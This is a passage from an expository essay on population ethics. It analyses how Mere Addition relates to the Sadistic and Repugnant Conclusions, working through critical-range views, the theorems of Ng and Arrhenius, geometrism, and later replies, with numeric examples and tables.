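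Under this ordering, adding a neutral life lowers a population's value by at most one point, so it cannot wipe out the value of a utopia. One could justify the bonus by saying that it is good for every life in a world to be worth living, and that the first neutral life spoils this. That may be unconvincing, but it is hard to call the ordering less plausible than the average view, which Franz and Spears count as a serious candidate. The claim in their title is safer if it is limited to orderings that economists have actually defended. The bonus is little use to most people who reject Mere Addition, because the total still dominates in large populations and leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

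### Without completeness

Unlike these orderings, critical-range views cannot compare every pair of populations. They replace the single critical level with a range, and rank one population above another of a different size only if it is better at every level in the range. If one population is better at some levels and worse at others, neither is better overall, and they are not equally good either. Thornley names Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz as defenders, along with John Broome, who interprets the range as one of indeterminacy.

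Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5. Adding a life at +1 to the person at 100 raises the score by one point if c = 0 and lowers it by four if c = 5, so the new population is neither better nor worse. Adding good lives never makes a population worse, because it always raises the score at c = 0. But the new population is often not "at least as good" either. Without completeness, "not worse" does not imply "at least as good", so each principle has a stronger and a weaker version.

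| Version | Mere Addition | Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion | Range from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Adding good lives is always at least as good as adding nobody | Adding good lives is always at least as good as adding bad lives | Violates both |
| Weaker | Adding good lives is never worse than adding nobody | Adding bad lives is never better than adding good lives | Satisfies both |

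The test of the second principle compares adding two lives at +1 with adding one life at −1. Adding the two lives scores higher at c = 0 (102 versus 99) but lower at c = 5 (87 versus 89), so neither addition is better.

Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, considers a range from 0 to 5 and finds that the view denies Mere Addition and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Proposition 1 does not rule out this combination, which pairs the stronger version of one principle with the weaker version of the other. Nebel adds that the view implies a Weak Sadistic Conclusion, on which adding bad lives is not always worse than adding good ones. This can also be hard to accept, since it means that adding one person at −1,000 is not worse than adding 252 people at +1. At c = 5, the changes in score are −1,005 and −1,008 respectively.

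Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, point out that philosophers often confuse this kind of view with critical-band utilitarianism, which requires one population to be at least as good as another at every level in the range, rather than better. The two views differ at the ends of the range. If zero belongs to the range, adding a neutral life makes things worse on a critical-band view, but on a critical-range view the two populations are not comparable. The verdicts in the table depend on lives strictly above or below zero, so they are the same on both views.

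The weaker versions are still linked in one direction. If u is better than u ∪ v, where v is a list of n good lives, then by Pareto u is better than u ∪ (0)ₙ, and the proof of Proposition 1 can continue from there with all n lives together. This argument doesn't need completeness, but it does need strict rankings to survive small changes, a form of Continuity that no longer follows from the closed-set definition. With a range from 3 to 5, for example, adding one person at +1 is worse than adding nobody, and adding one person at −1 is better than adding three at +1.

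For the stronger versions, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion no longer implies Mere Addition once completeness is dropped. Suppose one-person populations are not comparable with larger ones, and total utility settles every other comparison. Then adding good lives is always at least as good as adding bad ones, but adding a good life to a one-person population is not at least as good as adding nobody. This ranking satisfies every axiom in Proposition 1 except completeness.

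Proposition 2 still holds for the stronger versions, since it relies only on transitivity. The weaker versions need more care, because "not worse than" is not transitive. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, quotes an example from Parfit in which being a writer might be no better for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer, even though the more successful writing career is better than the less successful one. So even if good lives never make things worse and bad lives never make things better, adding the bad lives could still be better than adding the good ones. This is impossible if adding bad lives is always strictly worse than adding nobody, as it is on the range from 0 to 5. If adding the bad lives were better than adding the good ones, adding nobody would then be better still, and the good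 lives would have made things worse.

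## What follows for the Repugnant Conclusion

In 1989 Ng proved that no social ordering can satisfy both Mere Addition and a principle called Non-Antiegalitarianism while avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion who respond by giving up Mere Addition face a further problem, because the equivalence means they must also accept the Sadistic Conclusion.

Non-Antiegalitarianism holds that if two populations are the same size, a perfectly equal one with higher total welfare is better than an unequal one with lower total welfare. Egalitarians favor the equal distribution and utilitarians favor the higher total, so neither has an obvious reason to object.

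### Ng's theorem in numbers

Mere Addition implies that adding 990 people at welfare level 1 to a population of ten people at level 100 gives a population at least as good as the original. The new population has 1,000 people and a total welfare of 1,990. If all 1,000 people were at level 2 instead, the total would be 2,000, so Non-Antiegalitarianism implies that this equal population is better. By transitivity, 1,000 people at level 2 are better than the original ten at level 100.

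The same argument works for any high level and any low one. To get from n people at h to a better population at ε, choose a positive level δ below ε and add m people at δ, where

m > n(h − ε) / (ε − δ).

The average is then below ε, so an equal population at ε has a higher total. For example, adding 200,000 people at 0.005 is enough to get from ten people at 100 to lives at 0.01.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical level (c = 5) |
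|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 950 |
| 10 people at 100 and 990 at 1 | 1,990 | 1.99 | −3,010 |
| 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 | −3,000 |

On the total view, both steps are improvements. On the other two views, adding the 990 people makes the outcome much worse, and equalizing afterwards makes up for very little of that loss.

### Replacing Mere Addition

Under the axioms of Proposition 1, any ordering that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion satisfies Mere Addition, so Ng's first step holds. Franz and Spears conclude that avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion can replace Mere Addition in the theorem. No ordering that satisfies the three basic axioms, Consistent Expansion and Non-Antiegalitarianism can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. The orderings that satisfy Mere Addition but violate Negative Expansion do not affect this result, because it does not use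 Proposition 2.

Apart from the two principles, Ng's argument assumes only transitivity, while the new version also assumes completeness, Pareto, Continuity and Consistent Expansion. Without Consistent Expansion, the new version would be false, because Sakamoto's ordering, the bounded total plus a geometric mean, satisfies all the other assumptions and avoids both conclusions. It gives the three populations in the table scores of 101.6, 2.6 and 3.6, so Ng's argument fails at the first step under this ordering. Critical-level leximin also avoids both conclusions, but by violating Continuity.

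### Four related theorems

Sakamoto proves a similar result using, instead of Consistent Expansion, a weak condition on adding one neutral life: for any population of good lives, there is some way to make those people better off, or at least no worse off, so that the resulting population plus one neutral life is at least as good as the original. Mere Addition and Continuity imply this condition because, under them, adding a neutral life doesn't make the original population worse.

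Suppose ten people are at welfare level 100, and raising them all to 110 would make up for adding one neutral life. Sakamoto's lemma says that further neutral lives make no difference to an ordering that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, so we can add 1,090 neutral lives instead of one. There are now 1,100 people with a total welfare of 1,100. Spreading this total evenly puts everyone at 1, which a mild equality condition ranks as no worse. So 1,100 people at any level slightly above 1 are better than the original ten.

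Anyone who avoids both conclusions by rejecting the condition on neutral lives, while keeping Continuity and the rest, must say that adding one neutral life can make an outcome worse in a way that no improvement in the other lives could make up for. That is harder to defend than a violation of Consistent Expansion. The total view with a small bonus for the lowest utility violates Consistent Expansion but satisfies Sakamoto's condition, because one extra point of utility for someone else makes up for the lost bonus.

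Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 needs neither Continuity nor Consistent Expansion. It assumes a complete ordering, an equality condition slightly weaker than Non-Antiegalitarianism, and three other conditions:

- **Dominance:** if two populations have the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Addition Principle:** if adding some people who are worse off than everyone already there makes a population worse, adding more people at even lower levels is at least as bad.
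- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority:** for some number q, adding q excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding q + 1 lives barely worth living.

Suppose an ordering meets all these conditions and avoids both conclusions. Let 100 stand for an excellent life and 1 to 4 for lives barely worth living. For suitable p and q, and a large enough m, each population in the table is at least as good as the next.

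| | Population | Reason it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p + q + m people at 2 | Equality, with a higher total |
| 2 | p + q people at 100, m at 1 | Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion |
| 3 | p + q people at 100, one at −1 | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| 4 | p people at 100, q + 1 at 4 | Addition Principle and avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion |
| 5 | p people at 100, q + m at 3 | |

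Populations 1 and 5 are the same size, and everyone in population 5 is better off than everyone in population 1. Dominance therefore implies that population 5 is better, which contradicts the chain.

Population 4 is not worse than population 5 if the ordering avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and satisfies the Addition Principle. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion means that some group of p excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives at level 4, and therefore at least as good as population 5, whose average is below 4. If population 4 were worse than population 5, it would also be worse than the p excellent lives alone, so adding the q + 1 lives at level 4 would be bad. By the Addition Principle, adding q + m lives at level 3 would then be at least as bad, so population 4 could not be worse than population 5.

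Minimal Non-Extreme Priority excludes both Sakamoto's ordering and critical-level leximin. Under both, one slightly bad life outweighs any number of excellent lives added with it. A critic of the Repugnant Conclusion who avoids Franz and Spears's version by adopting either ordering therefore has to defend giving one slightly bad life that much weight.

The other two theorems restrict the form of the ordering. Theorem 5.4 in the 2005 book by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson states that no ordering that ranks equal-sized populations by total utility can avoid both conclusions. The theorem assumes a regularity condition, which Bossert and colleagues describe as weaker than assuming that every population has a critical level.

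Bossert and colleagues generalize this result. In the class of orderings they consider, a population of n people all at level a has the score f(n)(a − γ), where γ is a fixed reference level and f is positive and never falls as n grows. Their theorems also assume a limit property for unequal populations: if we keep adding people at level 1 to any population, the result must eventually rank no higher than a population of the same size with everyone at 1.01, and no lower than one with everyone at 0.99. The same must hold for any smaller margin. Under these assumptions, an ordering that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion (Theorem 1) and violates Mere Addition (Theorem 2).

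The proof of Theorem 2 resembles Ng's, but uses the limit property in place of Non-Antiegalitarianism. Suppose ten people at 100 are at least as good as any larger number at 2. If enough people at 1 are added to the ten, the limit property implies that the result is no better than an equally large population at 1.5. That population is worse than the same number of people at 2, and so worse than the ten alone. Mere Addition therefore fails.

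Bossert and colleagues cite the equivalence as further evidence that the two principles are similar, but neither result covers every case the other does. Their theorems apply to orderings based on the median person's utility, which violate Pareto, one of Franz and Spears's axioms. Rank-discounted views satisfy all of those axioms but violate the limit property.

### Geometrism

The equivalence alone does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion. An ordering can satisfy Mere Addition and avoid both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions if it violates Non-Antiegalitarianism. The philosopher Theodore Sider described one such ordering, now known as geometrism, in 1991. It ranks the people at or above zero from best off to worst off, multiplies their welfare levels by 1, β, β² and so on, with β between 0 and 1, and sums the results. It does the same for people below zero, starting with the worst off,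 and adds the two sums.

With β = 0.9, the weights add up to less than ten, however many people there are. A population of people at 1 therefore always scores below 10, while one person at 100 scores 100, so geometrism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding a good life always raises the score, because the newcomer lowers the weights only of people who are no better off, and their contribution to the score falls by less than the newcomer adds. Adding a bad life lowers the score for the same reason, so by Proposition 2 geometrism also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.

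The problem is that this scoring can rank an unequal population above an equal one with a higher total. Two people at 19.5 and 0 score 19.5, while two people at 10 each score only 19. In Ng's argument, adding the 990 people raises the score slightly, from 651 to 655, but equalizing then lowers it to 20.

Arrhenius adds an objection he credits to the philosopher Krister Bykvist. In a world where 100 people all live in the same hell, at −100, adding one more such person lowers the score by less than 0.003, because that person gets so little weight. Adding someone at +1 raises the score by a full point, because that person is the only one above zero. Geometrism therefore ranks creating both people as better than creating neither.

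Sider did not advocate the view, because of its extreme results for distributive justice. Franz and Spears report that economists have never entertained violating Non-Antiegalitarianism. Parfit was less sure of the principle. He suggested to Arrhenius that it might not be convincing if the good things in life were of much worse quality in the equal population. This could describe Ng's last step, where ten excellent lives disappear so that everyone can have a life at 2. Arrhenius replies that we can assume the good things are equally good in both populations and differ only in how they are distributed.

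### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Franz and Spears say that their result may increase the pressure to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. They are right to hedge, since one can instead accept the Sadistic Conclusion or reject an axiom.

Spears and Budolfson (2021) make a stronger case in *Repugnant conclusions*, arguing that every plausible ordering implies some form of the Repugnant Conclusion, so avoiding it cannot be a reason to choose one ordering over another. The usual definition compares two populations on their own. Spears and Budolfson also allow an unaffected group that belongs to both, since every real choice leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died.

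This change can reverse the average view's ranking. Suppose 10,000 people have neutral lives, at welfare 0, whatever we do. Adding ten people at welfare 100 raises the average to about 0.10, but adding 2,000 people at welfare 1 raises it to about 0.17. The average view therefore favors the larger group of barely good lives, although it would favor the ten excellent lives if nobody else existed.

Spears and Budolfson argue that if the original conclusion is bad enough to rule out an ordering, the version with unaffected people must be too, because those people have nothing to do with what seemed repugnant. A defender of the average view could reply that adding the barely good lives is better only because it raises the average of a poor world, not because quantity makes up for quality.

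The unaffected group makes no difference to the comparison on the critical-level view, because it adds the same amount to both scores. But with a critical level of c = 5, a large enough population of lives just above 5 is better than any population of excellent lives, which Sakamoto discusses as a weak form of the Repugnant Conclusion. To cover every plausible ordering, Spears and Budolfson also extend the definition to populations of equal size, where small changes for many people are weighed against large changes for a few. Their argument is only as strong as the claim that these wider forms are as bad as Parfit's version.

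In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 other scholars published *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion*, a joint statement that an acceptable theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The statement shows that many specialists no longer require a theory to avoid it, but the number of signatories doesn't help an opponent decide which premise to give up.

Some people hope to keep Mere Addition only where it is most compelling. Ng thought his theory could do this if the value of adding a person fell slowly enough as the population grew. Arrhenius points out that the theory then behaves more like the total view. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, test this idea on two leading variable-value views. They assume a very weak instance of Mere Addition and plausible figures for the size and welfare of the world's population over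 time. On these assumptions, both views are nearly totalist and have implications that should trouble anyone who rejects the total view only because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Accepting the Sadistic Conclusion

Walter Bossert accepts the Sadistic Conclusion instead. Franz and Spears report that he wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and to keep rankings from depending on whether unaffected people exist. Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level does both. Bossert argues that its supporters should find both of the additions compared in the Sadistic Conclusion "not very attractive to begin with".

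On some views that imply the Sadistic Conclusion, adding nobody is better than adding either the good lives or the bad ones, which makes the conclusion seem much less sadistic than its name suggests. But this defense will persuade only people who already reject Mere Addition. It also doesn't help the average view in a terrible world, where adding a bad life can be better than adding nobody.

### Reading the equivalence in reverse

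Tomi Francis doubts that the Sadistic Conclusion is independent evidence against rejecting Mere Addition. In *Repugnance without Mere Addition* (listed on PhilPeople as forthcoming in *Economics and Philosophy*), Francis argues that avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion seems compelling only because adding good lives does not seem bad. If adding good lives can be bad, there is little reason to expect it always to be less bad than adding bad lives. On this view, someone who already had good reasons to reject Mere Addition learns little from the equivalence.

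Francis applies the same reasoning to the weaker condition that adding some large enough group of terrible lives is worse than adding any number of good ones. Let B be the terrible group, and let A be a population with trillions of excellent lives for every life in B. People who reject Mere Addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion think that adding enough barely good lives to A can make it worse than Z, a population in which every life is barely worth living. But A and B together may be no worse than Z, because the excellent lives so outnumber the terrible ones. If so, adding B to A is not worse than adding the barely good lives, and even the weaker condition fails.

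Francis therefore uses a condition that does not involve adding anyone to an existing population. The condition is that some population of bad lives is, on its own, worse than any population made up only of good lives. This remains plausible even if Mere Addition is false. Critical-level views with a positive critical level violate this condition because they imply the Very Sadistic Conclusion, and Francis counts this as a reason to reject them.

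The theorem combines this condition with two assumptions about trade-offs between people. The first is that enough small gains to worse-off people outweigh a small loss to one better-off person. The second is that enough large gains to people with barely good lives outweigh a small loss to anyone. The theorem also assumes that small steps connect any two levels of well-being and that "better than" is never circular. It does not require completeness or full transitivity.

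Given these assumptions, adding excellent lives cannot always be better than adding terrible lives along with a great many barely good ones. To see why, suppose it is always better, and start with a huge population of barely good lives.

1. Raising most people slightly is an improvement, even if some others fall to a terrible level.
2. Replacing the barely good lives and some of the terrible ones with excellent lives is a further improvement, by the supposition.
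3. If enough terrible lives remain, raising them slightly is better still, even if the excellent lives fall to the same bad level.
4. Every life is now bad, so by Francis's condition this population is worse than the one we started with.

Each change was an improvement, yet the last population is worse than the first, so "better than" has run in a circle.

The conclusion concerns additions to an existing population, as in Spears and Budolfson's wider definition. A view can therefore still avoid Parfit's original version, as the average view does. Francis would accept that adding the terrible and barely good lives can be better than adding the excellent ones, but does not expect many others to agree.
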